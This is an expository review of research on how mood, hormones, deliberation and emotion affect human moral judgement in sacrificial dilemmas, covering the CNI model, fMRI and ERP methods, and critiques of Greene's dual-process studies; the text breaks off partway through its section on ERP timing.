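# How mood, hormones and rewards shift moral judgement: evidence from brain imaging and event-related potentials

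## How moral judgement is tested and what brain recordings can show

Moral judgement is the evaluation of an act as right, wrong or permissible. Psychologists long studied it mainly as a form of reasoning, by asking people to explain their answers to moral questions. Since about 2000, many researchers have also studied how much those answers depend on a person's mood, stress and testosterone level at the time, and on whether money is on offer. They change one of these factors, or find people who already differ in it, then ask everyone the same moral questions and compare the answers. Some also record brain activity while people decide, using either functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, or event-related potentials (ERPs), which are averaged voltages from the scalp.

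In a typical case, you run a hospital in a developing country. A foreign student who volunteers there has caught a rare virus that spreads easily and kills children and old people. Only one drug will stop the spread. The virus will not kill the student but the drug will, because she has an immune deficiency. Is it acceptable to give it to her? In two experiments that Gawronski and Ng (2024) review in *Beyond Trolleyology*, American undergraduates judged the same series of such cases while listening to either happy or neutral music. Those who heard happy music gave answers that followed moral norms, such as the norm against killing, less closely than those who heard neutral music did. Because the experiments compared two groups of people, they show an average difference between two moods but can't show whether any particular student would change her mind.

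A state is a temporary condition, such as a mood that lasts about as long as the music, while a trait is a lasting characteristic of a person, such as habitual callousness. Emotions also differ in their source. Horror at the thought of killing the student is an integral emotion because the case itself causes it, whereas cheerfulness from the music is an incidental emotion because its cause is unrelated to the case. The source matters when evaluating an emotion's effect on judgement, because a person might defend her horror as a response to something important in the case, but hardly anyone would offer the music as a reason.

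Participants may be asked for a moral judgement ("Is it acceptable to give her the drug?") or for a moral choice, meaning what they would do ("Would you give it?"). The same person may answer the two questions differently.

### The trolley problem and its two confounds

Most experiments in this field use sacrificial dilemmas, scenarios where harming one person would save several. The two best known come from philosophy. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Although both dilemmas weigh one life against five, people approve of pulling the lever more readily than pushing the man. Bago and colleagues, cited by Gawronski and Ng, found this difference in all 45 countries they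 studied. Joshua Greene, who ran the first well-known fMRI experiments on such dilemmas, distinguished personal ones like the footbridge, which involve direct harm to a particular victim, from impersonal ones like the switch.

Psychologists call approving the sacrifice a utilitarian response, because it favours the better total outcome, and refusing it a deontological response, because it follows the rule against harm. These labels describe only the answers, and someone who would pull the lever may have no opinion about utilitarianism.

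The standard method counts how often a person gives the utilitarian answer. But in these dilemmas anyone who endorses the better outcome also rejects the norm, so the count cannot show whether a person cares more about consequences or less about norms. People high in psychopathy, a trait that includes callousness and lack of remorse, give more utilitarian answers than other people do. It seems likelier that they mind killing less than that they care more about everyone's welfare. When Gawronski and Ng pooled studies that measured sensitivity to norms and to consequences separately, psychopathy was associated with much weaker sensitivity to norms (a correlation of −0.45) and slightly weaker sensitivity to consequences (−0.15).

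A second confound is that the utilitarian answer usually requires acting, while the deontological answer requires doing nothing. This can be reversed in a changed footbridge case, where the man is already about to fall in front of the trolley, his body would stop it, and you could grab his arm. Here the deontological answer is to grab him and the utilitarian answer is to let him fall. Someone who would neither push the man in the original case nor grab him in this one has given one answer of each kind, but the simplest description is that they prefer not to act. Many people see harm through action as worse than the same harm through inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of dilemma measures, also mentions the simpler motive that people may not want to get involved.

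### The CNI model

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), proposed a way to pull these influences apart. Their CNI model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each lies between 0 and 1, and a value of I above 0.5 means a leaning towards doing nothing. To estimate them, researchers write every scenario in four versions. The norm either forbids the action or prescribes it, and the benefits of acting are either greater or smaller than the costs. The hospital case works like this:

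| Type of dilemma | Hospital version | Probability of favouring action |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater | The virus kills children and old people; the drug stops it but kills the student. Give it? | C + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
| Forbidden, benefits smaller | The virus causes stomach cramps; the drug stops it but kills the student. Give it? | (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
| Prescribed, benefits greater | The virus causes cramps in others but will kill the student unless she flies home, which may spread it. Let her go? | C + (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |
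| Prescribed, benefits smaller | The same, but the virus kills children and old people. Let her go? | (1−C)N + (1−C)(1−N)(1−I) |

The equations come from a branching tree. With probability C, the person chooses the better outcome, whatever the norm. In the remaining 1−C of cases, the person follows the norm with probability N. In the remaining (1−C)(1−N) of cases, neither the outcome nor the norm determines the answer, and the person favours inaction with probability I and action with probability 1−I. So a person can answer "give the drug" in the first version either because it leads to the better outcome or, when neither the outcome nor the norm determines the answer, because they favour action.

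Suppose a group has C = 0.25, N = 0.40 and I = 0.55. For the first version, the equation gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.4525, a predicted action rate of 45.3%. Now suppose a new state, such as a mood, changes only one of the three numbers.

| Type of dilemma | Baseline | N rises to 0.50 | I rises to 0.625 | C falls to 0.204 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, benefits greater | 45.3% | 41.9% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
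| Forbidden, benefits smaller | 20.3% | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Prescribed, benefits greater | 75.3% | 79.4% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| Prescribed, benefits smaller | 50.3% | 54.4% | 46.9% | 53.3% |

The first row has the structure of the trolley problem. A researcher who uses only that row sees utilitarian answers drop by 3.4 percentage points but cannot tell whether people care more about the norm, are more reluctant to act, or care less about the outcome. The other rows distinguish these explanations. Only a rise in N lowers the figures in the two forbidden rows and raises them in the two prescribed rows, and only a rise in I lowers all four.

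In practice, researchers work backwards from the four observed proportions to the values of C, N and I that best reproduce them. Because there are four proportions and only three unknowns, they can also check whether the model fits at all. For example, to test whether happy and neutral listeners differ in N, they force N to be equal in both groups and see whether the fit gets significantly worse.

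The older method can miss differences such as the one between judgement and choice. Gawronski and Ng pooled the studies that put the same dilemmas to people in both forms. Choices followed norms less closely than judgements did (a correlation of −0.15 with the form of the question) and leaned more towards inaction (0.22), while the weight on consequences hardly differed. These effects are small to medium, and in a trolley case the first makes people more likely to favour acting while the second makes them less likely to. In the worked example, if N fell from 0.40 to 0.30 and I rose from 0.55 to 0.614, the first row would stay at 45.3% and the trolley researcher would report no difference.

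A finding about people's choices does not automatically carry over to their judgements. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) gave three personal dilemmas, including the footbridge, to 334 first-year psychology students in Montpellier. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher means more utilitarian, judgements averaged 2.61 and choices 2.29. Half the students read a full scenario, and half saw only the judgement and choice questions, which for the footbridge already mentioned the stranger, the trolley and the five workmen. Reading the scenario made students more willing to push but did not change their judgements. This seems to be partly because the full text states that pushing is the only way and that it will work, which made the sacrifice look more plausible. However, everyone answered the judgement question first, and Carron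 and colleagues accept that this answer may have influenced the second.

Baron and Goodwin, in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the CNI model depends on large numbers of "perverse" responses, in which people act when the norm and the outcome both favour inaction, or hold back when both favour action. In the baseline column above, 20.3% of answers to the second version and 24.7% of answers to the third are of this kind. People who answer that way may understand the scenario differently from the researchers who wrote it. If so, a trait such as psychopathy could appear to affect N or C because it changes how people read an ambiguous item. Feng and Liu (2022), in *Resolving the Limitations of the CNI Model in Moral Decision Making*, discuss a transplant scenario in which a surgeon could kill a comatose patient, who will die anyway, and give his organs to five people with unspecified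 "health problems". The design treats the benefits as smaller than the costs, but a reader might reasonably think that anyone who needs a new organ is in serious danger.

Feng and Liu also object to the order of the branches. N applies only to answers that C has not already settled, so its value depends on C coming first. They favour the CAN algorithm, which takes plain differences between the four proportions. On the baseline column it gives the same C as the model, 0.25, but an N of 0.30 instead of 0.40, because it calculates N as a share of all answers rather than of the three quarters that remain after C. Both ways of counting are legitimate. But in the last column, where only the model's C has changed, the CAN version of N also rises, from 0.30 to 0.32. An experimenter can therefore report one effect or two depending on the method used.

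Gawronski and Ng reply that the original findings all held when C and N swapped places, and that the two methods almost always agree once the analyst controls for the overlap between the CAN scores. They also report an item-by-item check that supported every scenario except one about an abduction, which they advise others to drop. Their reply to Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer is weaker. That study let participants skip dilemmas and found that norms prescribing action weighed more heavily than norms forbidding it, although the model assumes a single N for both. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option itself produced this result. Gawronski co-wrote both the model and its main defence, so some caution is warranted. Even so, a simple count of utilitarian answers has a worse problem, because it always mixes all three influences.

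### What fMRI and ERPs measure

People's answers alone do not show what happened in their brains beforehand, and each of the two common recording methods shows only part of that activity.

fMRI depends on blood. When neurons in a region become more active, the local supply of oxygen-rich blood rises, and because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood have different magnetic properties, the scanner can detect the change. The signal is slow. It peaks around five seconds after the neural activity and takes perhaps ten seconds more to settle. In space it does much better: the scanner divides the brain into small cubes, or voxels, commonly two or three millimetres on a side, though each still contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Researchers can therefore tell activity in the amygdala from activity in the insula, a few centimetres away, but not whether it began 200 or 600 milliseconds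 after a person read the decisive word.

The signal also has no useful zero, since all living brain tissue uses oxygen, so researchers map the difference between conditions. For example, they subtract the average signal during impersonal dilemmas from the average during personal ones. If the personal dilemmas are also longer, more vivid or stranger, the difference will include the effects of reading, imagery and surprise. Researchers test each voxel for a difference, and a scan may contain 50,000 voxels. A test that wrongly reports an effect one time in twenty would flag about 2,500 of them in a brain where nothing differed. Analysts have to correct for this, and a small study that corrects properly will often miss real effects.

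To measure event-related potentials (ERPs), researchers place electrodes on the scalp, which pick up the summed electrical activity of large groups of neurons with almost no delay. They cut the recording into segments, align them to the moment a word or picture appeared, and average them. The average is a wave with peaks and troughs at particular times, some of which researchers have linked to attention or motivation. Researchers can time this activity to within a few milliseconds, but they can locate it only poorly, because the skull blurs the voltage and many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same pattern on the scalp.

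Researchers average over many trials because the response is tiny compared with the brain's other activity. Suppose the response is 2 microvolts and the background on a single trial varies with a standard deviation of 20 microvolts. Averaging *n* trials divides the background by the square root of *n*, which leaves 4 microvolts after 25 trials, 2 after 100 and 1 after 400. The original CNI set has 24 dilemmas, six of each type, and six trials leave about 8 microvolts of noise in one person's average. Averaging over 30 people reduces that to about 1.5, before allowing for real differences between them. ERP researchers therefore often prefer short sentences or pictures to paragraph-long dilemmas, because they gain trials and a clear starting moment. But a quick evaluation of a picture may not involve the thinking a person does about the student in the hospital.

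Averaging can also make a response look weaker than it is. If a state such as stress makes the response come early on some trials and late on others, the averaged peak will be lower and broader, even though each response was as large as before.

### Reading the mind from an active region

Suppose that a subtraction shows more activity in the amygdala when people refuse to push the man. Concluding that they refused out of fear would be a reverse inference, a step from an active region back to a mental process. Sound experiments have found activity in the amygdala when researchers frighten people, but inferring fear from that activity also requires knowing how often the region is active without fear.

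Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how strongly activity in a brain region suggests that a task involved emotion. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve some emotion and 40% of tasks that do not, and that before the scan there was a 50% chance that emotion was involved. Seeing the activity raises that chance to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%, so it provides some evidence of emotion, but not much. If the region were active in only 10% of the unemotional tasks, the chance would be 89%. The inference is stronger when the region is more selective, but many regions that appear in moral research are not very selective. The insula, for instance, is active during pain, disgust and unfair treatment. Several of the midline areas that were more active for personal dilemmas in Greene's first experiment were considered emotional areas at the time, but most belong to a network that is also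 active when people imagine scenes.

Treating a high N as a sign of feeling and a high C as a sign of thinking would be the same mistake, even without a scanner. This reading comes easily because the influential dual-process model attributes deontological answers to automatic emotion and utilitarian ones to deliberate calculation. Gawronski and Ng insist that the parameters only describe patterns of answers, and their pooled data support this. Measures and manipulations of careful thinking were associated with a higher C, as the dual-process model would predict, but the correlation was tiny (0.08), and the one with N was slightly larger (0.12).

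### Correlating a state with judgement, and changing the state

Duke and Bègue tested patrons of French bars and found that those with more alcohol in their blood gave more utilitarian answers. This is a correlation, so alcohol may not have changed the answers. Perhaps people who are careless about harm to themselves drink more and are also less troubled by harm to strangers in the dilemmas. Gawronski and Ng report that Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues tested the effect of alcohol by randomly assigning 329 Polish adults to drink alcohol, juice, or juice sprayed with alcohol so that it would pass for an alcoholic drink. After 51 minutes, everyone answered the dilemmas as choices. Alcohol had no significant effect on the switch case, the footbridge case or any of the three CNI parameters. With roughly 110 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect, but its sample was substantially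 larger and its dose higher than in earlier studies. The correlation in the bars therefore more likely came from differences between the people who drank more and those who drank less.

Brannon and colleagues measured the natural testosterone of 200 American students, then gave them either testosterone or a placebo through the nose, without the students or the experimenters knowing which. Students with higher natural levels were less sensitive to norms in their choices, but those given testosterone became more sensitive to norms than the placebo group. If this single study is right, a researcher who measured only natural levels would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

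Random assignment shows that a manipulation had an effect, but not which part of it was responsible. In five experiments on social power, two procedures meant to produce "high power" had opposite effects. Students who played the supervisor in a role-play became more sensitive to norms than those in the low-power role, while students who recalled a time when they had held power became less sensitive than those who recalled having little. A happy song and a happy memory could likewise have different effects on moral judgement, even though both are meant to improve mood.

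An experiment that assigns moods at random and scans every participant can show that mood changed both the answers and the activity in some brain region, but not that the activity changed the answers, because mood could have affected each separately. Testing that link requires altering the region's activity, for example through brain stimulation, or studying patients in whom the region is damaged. Showing that one person's judgement shifts requires testing that person in both moods and knowing how much their answers vary from week to week when their mood stays the same.

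## Emotional engagement in fMRI studies

Most people feel something when they consider pushing a man off a footbridge, but that feeling may not be why they refuse. Someone might decide on other grounds that pushing is wrong and feel horrified because of that decision, in which case less horror would not make them more willing to push. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether emotion occurs during moral judgement (the accompaniment claim) and whether changing the emotion would change the judgement (the causal claim). Brain scans mostly provide evidence about the accompaniment claim, though researchers have often cited them in support of the causal claim.

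### Greene's first scans

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Joshua Greene and four colleagues began with the philosophical puzzle that it is hard to find a principle that justifies pulling the lever in the switch dilemma but not pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma. One suggestion is that pushing the man uses him as a means to save the others, while the person on the side track just happens to be in the way. But if the side track loops back to the main one, so that only that person's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five, pulling the lever also uses him as a means, and most people still approve. Greene proposed a psychological explanation, that people refuse to push the man because the thought of pushing someone to his death upsets them more than the thought of pulling a lever.

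In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates each answered 60 dilemmas in the scanner. Some were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders sorted the moral ones into personal and impersonal. A dilemma counted as personal if one could reasonably expect the action to cause serious bodily harm to particular people, and if the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. The switch dilemma fails the second condition because the lever only redirects a trolley that was already going to kill people. Personal dilemmas included taking one person's organs to save five and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Impersonal ones included keeping the money in a lost wallet.

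Each dilemma filled three screens of text, and the last screen asked whether the action was "appropriate". Participants read at their own pace, and the researchers analysed about 16 seconds of brain images around each button press. The medial frontal gyrus, posterior cingulate gyrus and angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked to emotion, were more active during personal dilemmas than during impersonal or non-moral ones. Frontal and parietal areas that earlier studies had linked to working memory were less active during personal dilemmas. The second experiment gave nearly the same results, although the difference in the frontal working-memory area disappeared. Nine people is a very small sample, but the second experiment retested areas identified in the first, which makes it less likely that the main differences were due to chance.

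It is less certain what these differences mean, because inferring emotion from activity in these areas is a reverse inference. Greene has since stopped treating that activity as mainly emotional. In one of his earlier checks, five participants named the colours of emotional words taken from the dilemmas, and the supposedly emotional areas did not respond significantly. Greene used this to argue that upsetting words alone could not explain the main result, but it also makes it harder to treat activity in those areas as a measure of emotion. The first scanner also could not image the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, which some researchers already thought was important for moral judgement.

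The personal and impersonal dilemmas also differed in how much harm and gore they described. Horne and Powell (2016), in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, point out that every personal dilemma in Greene's battery seems to involve physical harm, while only about half of the impersonal ones do. The personal dilemmas are also grislier: one involves cutting off a man's head, while an impersonal counterpart involves venting deadly fumes into a room. When 215 people rated dilemmas from either this battery or a revised one, they rated Greene's personal dilemmas as both more harmful and more graphic than his impersonal ones. The differences in brain activity may therefore have come from reading about gore, regardless of how personal the action was.

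### The response times and McGuire's reanalysis

Greene based the causal claim on response times. If refusal is the automatic emotional response to a personal dilemma, people who approve must overcome that response and should take longer to answer. Similarly, in the Stroop task, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green, because they cannot help reading the word. In the second experiment, approvals of personal dilemmas were slower than refusals, while impersonal and non-moral dilemmas showed no significant difference. To Greene, this strongly suggested that the emotional responses influenced the judgements and did not merely occur alongside them.

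McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed these data dilemma by dilemma and found that the effect came from a few personal dilemmas that almost everybody rejected quickly. The standard battery contains several such cases with little to be said for the action, such as abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. When they excluded the rarely approved items, the difference in response times disappeared.

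To see how this can happen, suppose everyone rejects ten easy dilemmas in 4 seconds each, while ten hard dilemmas split people evenly and take 7 seconds whichever answer they give. All the approvals come from hard dilemmas, so they average 7 seconds. Two-thirds of the refusals come from easy dilemmas, so refusals average 5 seconds. Approvals look two seconds slower, even though approving a hard dilemma takes no longer than rejecting it.

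Greene had considered a related problem, that people may be slow to give an unusual answer. He therefore included personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harmful act. In the crying baby dilemma, you are hiding from enemy soldiers, and your baby's crying will get everyone killed unless you smother the baby. Approvals in such dilemmas were still slower than refusals in dilemmas like the footbridge. However, this again compares different dilemmas, and people may be slow to answer the crying baby dilemma whichever answer they give.

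Later timings suggest that it is. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Cummins and Cummins gave Illinois undergraduates 20 dilemmas to answer, 18 of them from Greene's materials. The table lists seven of these, with the average time taken by students who had no time limit. "Personal force" means that the agent uses their own muscles on the victim.

| Dilemma | Personal force | Intended harm | Utilitarian answers | Decision time |
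|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Yes | Yes | 5% | 2.8 s |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 15% | 3.1 s |
| Crying baby | Yes | Yes | 40% | 6.4 s |
| Sophie's choice | No | Yes | 41% | 7.1 s |
| Own terminally ill child or five workers | No | No | 52% | 7.4 s |
| Lifeboat | Yes | Yes | 67% | 3.7 s |
| Switch | No | No | 80% | 4.2 s |

People took longest to answer the dilemmas on which they were almost evenly divided, and personal force did not slow them down. They answered the six dilemmas that combined personal force with intended harm in 4.1 seconds on average, and the seven with neither in 6.1 seconds. An account in which the first group causes the strongest conflict would predict slower answers to that group.

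McGuire's reanalysis removes the part of the 2001 study that was meant to show that emotion influenced people's answers. It does not affect the brain differences between personal and impersonal dilemmas, because those did not depend on the response times. The broader theory could still be right, and Horne and Powell note that Greene has defended it without relying on the personal–impersonal distinction.

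### The dual-process account

That broader theory, the dual-process account, holds that people reach moral judgements through two processes that sometimes compete. As Cummins and Cummins describe it, imagining pushing the man off the footbridge provokes a fast negative reaction that favours refusing. This reaction depends on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes. A slower process in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), higher up on the outer side, compares one death with five and favours pushing. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detects the conflict and triggers extra control from the dlPFC. If this control prevails, you approve of pushing, and otherwise you refuse. In the switch dilemma, pulling a lever provokes only a weak reaction, so the comparison of lives determines the answer.

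In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene and his colleagues tested the role of conflict and control by comparing difficult personal dilemmas, such as the crying baby, with personal dilemmas that people answered quickly. The anterior cingulate and the dlPFC were more active during the difficult ones. Among the difficult dilemmas, parts of the dlPFC were also more active when people gave the utilitarian answer.

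Response time confounds the comparison of difficult and easy dilemmas. The fMRI signal builds up while a person works on a task, so a dilemma that takes seven seconds will tend to produce more signal than one that takes three, even if the brain does the same thing in both. The comparison of utilitarian and deontological answers is more informative because it uses only hard dilemmas, but it is still correlational. People who approve of smothering the baby may need cognitive control to suppress their horror, or they may just be thinking through more details of the scenario.

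The theory makes two predictions that experiments can test more directly. People should give fewer utilitarian answers when they have less time or attention to deliberate, and more when something weakens their emotional reaction.

### Less time and attention for deliberation

Greene and colleagues tested the first of these predictions in 2008 by having people search for digits on a screen while they judged difficult personal dilemmas. The extra task slowed utilitarian answers and left deontological ones at about the same speed, as expected if only utilitarian answers need control. But it hardly changed how many people gave each answer. Suter and Hertwig, whose study Cummins and Cummins describe, instead limited how long people had to answer. This reduced utilitarian answers when the harm was intended and involved personal force, but not in other dilemmas.

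Cummins and Cummins suspected that reading time had affected this result, since slow readers might have had less time left to decide. They made the text scroll past at a fixed speed, then gave one group unlimited time and the other about 4.4 seconds, followed by a warning and two more seconds. The time limit again reduced utilitarian answers. However, the dilemmas with personal force and intended harm did not produce the most conflict, measured by slow decisions and disagreement between participants.

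A second experiment ruled out the explanation that rushed people simply say "no". Half the participants judged whether it was appropriate to act, and the other half judged whether it was appropriate to refuse, so "yes" was the utilitarian answer for one group and the deontological answer for the other. Time pressure favoured the deontological answer in both groups. In a third experiment, people who rated the pleasantness of attractive photographs before deciding gave more deontological answers than either of two comparison groups. If refusals came from a negative reaction, the pleasant task should have reduced them.

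The pooled evidence is weaker than these results suggest. Paul Rehren (2024) combined 68 effects from about 14,000 participants in published experiments that altered how much people deliberate, for example with time limits or a second task. The average effect was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, both overall and for personal dilemmas alone. This fits the tiny correlation that Gawronski and Ng found between careful thinking and sensitivity to consequences. Any effect of deliberation on people's answers is probably small.

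Even a large effect would not settle what role emotion plays. Horne and Powell point out that such experiments can show at most that deontological answers come from something fast or automatic. That might be an emotion, but it could also be a well-learned rule such as "don't kill", which a person can apply as quickly as they read a familiar word.

### Measuring the emotion

Horne and Powell measured emotion more simply, by asking people how they felt. Participants rated their current feelings, did a short filler task, read one dilemma and rated their feelings again before judging it. The questionnaire had separate scales for general negative and positive feelings, guilt, joviality and "hostility", which included anger and disgust. Subtracting the first ratings from the second gave each person's emotional reaction to the dilemma.

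In the first experiment, 261 people each read one dilemma from Greene's battery. Their negative feelings rose and their positive feelings fell, and the personal dilemmas produced a larger rise in negative feelings. This supports the claim that emotion accompanies moral judgement more directly than the scans do. Of the emotion scales, only hostility correlated reliably with approval (r = −0.18), with more hostile people less likely to approve.

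Greene's dilemmas differed in gore and harm, so Horne and Powell then revised a set of eight scenarios, each with a personal and an impersonal version. In one, a fire on a space station will spread unless the crew vents the oxygen from a module, and an astronaut is in the way. In the personal version, he is stuck in the doorway, and you would have to push him back inside, where he will die. In the impersonal version, you would press a switch that seals the door before he reaches it.

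The 616 people who read these matched dilemmas reacted strongly to both versions, and the personal ones were now only slightly more upsetting. If emotion caused the difference in judgement, that difference should have shrunk as well, but it did not. On a six-point scale, approval averaged 2.98 for personal dilemmas and 3.75 for impersonal ones, a gap at least as large as the one with Greene's original set (2.82 and 3.47).

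Individual reactions were also only weakly related to answers. Hostility correlated at −0.11 with approval, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation between people. Gender had a stronger correlation (−0.18) than any of the emotion scales. Horne and Powell estimated that personal dilemmas changed answers by 0.03 points on the six-point scale through anger and disgust, compared with 0.72 points by other routes.

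These numbers probably understate the role of emotion somewhat. A one-minute questionnaire could miss a flash of alarm, and measurement error in both the questionnaire and the single moral question pulls correlations towards zero. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of −0.22 would appear as −0.11, but even −0.22 is a weak correlation. The persistence of the personal–impersonal gap is harder to explain away, because it comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups. It suggests that people object to pushing for some reason other than how upset they report being.

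### Damage to the vmPFC

Some of the best evidence for the causal claim comes from people whose brain injuries changed their emotional responses. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six patients with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Such patients typically show less guilt and compassion than other people but reason normally on standard tests. The comparison groups were twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve with no brain damage.

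The vmPFC patients differed from the others only on personal dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues divided these 21 dilemmas by how much the comparison groups had agreed. In the eight "low-conflict" dilemmas, the comparison groups had agreed completely or almost completely, and the vmPFC patients answered as those groups did. In the other 13, which included the crying baby dilemma, the vmPFC patients gave clearly more utilitarian answers. Ciaramelli and colleagues found a similar shift in another group of vmPFC patients in the same year.

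This is better evidence than a scan of healthy people, because it shows that answers differ when the region does not work properly. Patients with damage elsewhere answered normally, so brain injury in general does not explain the difference. Ziaei, Togha and colleagues (2019), in *The Causal Role of Right Frontopolar Cortex in Moral Judgment*, likewise found no difference between ten healthy people and six patients with damage near the front tip of the right frontal lobe. With groups that small, however, they could have detected only a very large difference.

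It is less clear that the vmPFC patients answered differently because they felt less. The injury may also affect how they imagine a scene or combine several considerations. The patients do not lack all emotion, either. In another study, Koenigs and Tranel found that vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers of money more often than other people did, even though rejection left them with nothing, which looks more like anger than indifference. A count of utilitarian answers also cannot show whether the patients cared less about the norm or were just less reluctant to act.

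Drug experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly assign healthy people to a drug or a placebo. Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that can make people more emotionally reactive in the short term. The volunteers became less willing to approve of personal harm. Perkins and colleagues found the opposite with lorazepam, which reduces anxiety. Both results fit the causal claim, but the drugs act widely in the brain and may alter attention or inhibition as well as emotion.

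A more direct test would change only the emotion, which has proved difficult. Ziaei and colleagues also showed participants distressing pictures before some of the dilemmas. Healthy participants gave utilitarian answers 42% of the time after these pictures and 20% after neutral ones, but 45% before seeing any pictures. Each figure rests on only four personal dilemmas, so it is hard to say whether the distressing pictures had any effect.

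### How emotion and outcomes combine

The original dual-process account treats the vmPFC as a source of emotion and the dlPFC as the place where people overcome it, but later scanning studies changed this picture. In a 2014 experiment described in the Science News article *Scans suggest how the mind solves ethical dilemmas*, Amitai Shenhav and Greene scanned 35 people as they considered 48 scenarios. Participants sometimes reported only how they felt about the options, sometimes only which would have better results, and sometimes which was morally better overall. Activity in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, tracked how bad people said they felt about an action. The vmPFC was most active when they made the overall judgement, which suggests that it combines the emotional reaction with other considerations rather than producing the reaction itself.

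Hutcherson and colleagues (2015) had people rate individual actions by how they felt about them (emotional ratings) and by how much good or harm the actions would do (utilitarian ratings). The same people then judged combinations of these actions in the scanner. Activity in the anterior cingulate, the insula and part of the temporal lobe varied with the emotional ratings. The utilitarian ratings varied with activity in an upper middle part of the frontal lobes and in the temporoparietal junction, an area behind the ear that is also active when people think about what others know or want. Activity in the vmPFC was related to the overall moral judgement. Hutcherson and colleagues concluded that people form the two appraisals separately and in parallel, and that the vmPFC combines them.

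This is still a dual-process theory in a loose sense, but it differs from the original. The utilitarian appraisal does not mainly involve the dlPFC, and nothing has to suppress the emotion. The two appraisals are more like price and quality when someone buys a coat. As a rough illustration, suppose a person gives an action an emotional score *E* and an outcome score *U*, and approves if

*wE* + *U* > 0,

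where *w* is the weight on emotion. In a hard case with *E* = −6 and *U* = 4, a weight of 0.5 gives 1, so the person approves. If the weight rises to 0.8, the total falls to −0.8 and the person refuses. Now take an easy case where the outcome is bad too, such as abandoning a baby for convenience, with *E* = −6 and *U* = −3. The total is negative even when *w* is zero.

On this view, a change in emotion would alter answers only in finely balanced cases, which is the pattern Koenigs and colleagues found. This view could also explain why emotion predicts answers so poorly across people and dilemmas, since many cases would not be balanced closely enough for emotion to change the answer. But the scans do not prove that the combination works this way. They show that activity in certain areas rises and falls with people's ratings, and a different process could produce the same correlations.

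### Moral perception during a film

All of these experiments used short texts about situations that hardly anyone will ever face. Chen, Santavirta and colleagues (2026), in *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, tried something closer to ordinary life. They scanned 96 Finnish adults watching *Käsky*, a 70-minute film set in the Finnish Civil War. The viewers only had to watch attentively. Another 43 people saw the film in eight-second clips and rated how strongly each clip showed features such as care, betrayal, cheating and respect for authority, and how pleasant or arousing it was. The researchers then looked for brain areas whose activity rose and fell with these ratings.

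The 20 scales fell into four groups, which Chen and colleagues call virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. The temporoparietal junction and nearby parietal areas responded to all four. Scenes high in vice produced the most widespread activity, including in the amygdala, the insula and the anterior cingulate. So some of the areas active in studies of dilemmas also respond when people watch wrongdoing without being asked to judge it. The study is also a much better basis for mapping the areas involved than either of Greene's first experiments, because it had ten times as many participants and each of them watched over an hour of film.

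The film study does little to separate emotion from moral judgement, though. Its vice group includes the ratings for displeasure and arousal, because the immoral scenes in this film were mostly also unpleasant and exciting. A response in the amygdala could therefore reflect a scene's immorality, its emotional effect or both. The areas that responded to moral content also overlapped heavily with those that responded to social content in general, such as people interacting. The viewers in the scanner did not judge the scenes, so the study cannot show whether those who responded more strongly to a killing also condemned it more. To find that out, researchers would need the same people to judge the scenes. To test whether emotion changes moral judgement, they would also have to change how the viewers felt while keeping the events on screen the same.

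## Event-related potentials and the timing of moral judgement

The fMRI signal is too slow to show whether people's horror at the thought of pushing a man comes before or after their decision not to push him. ERPs are fast enough, at least in principle. If the horror drives the decision, signs of it should appear in the recording before signs of the decision. That order would not prove that the horror caused the decision, because an early feeling may have no influence on the answer. But if the horror reliably came after the decision, it could hardly be the cause.

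### From the options to the key press

Sarlo, Lotto and colleagues (2012), in *Temporal dynamics of cognitive-emotional interplay in moral decision-making*, recorded ERPs from 37 people as they answered 60 dilemmas. In the footbridge-type dilemmas, killing one person was the means of saving others, while in the trolley-type dilemmas the death was a foreseen but unintended side effect. *Will I Regret It?* (Pletti, Lotto and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of each type. In the footbridge-type example, you are on an observation tower in the savannah while a lion approaches four people behind a bush, and you could push another person off the tower to draw the lion away. In the trolley-type example, you are a fireman in a burning skyscraper, and closing the fire doors would save six people from the smoke but trap one man on his way down.

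After reading each dilemma, Sarlo's participants saw a slide showing only the letters A and B. A meant letting the people die, and B meant killing one person to save them. They pressed a key to choose, then rated how unpleasant and how arousing the decision had felt. They chose B less often in footbridge-type dilemmas and found those decisions more unpleasant.

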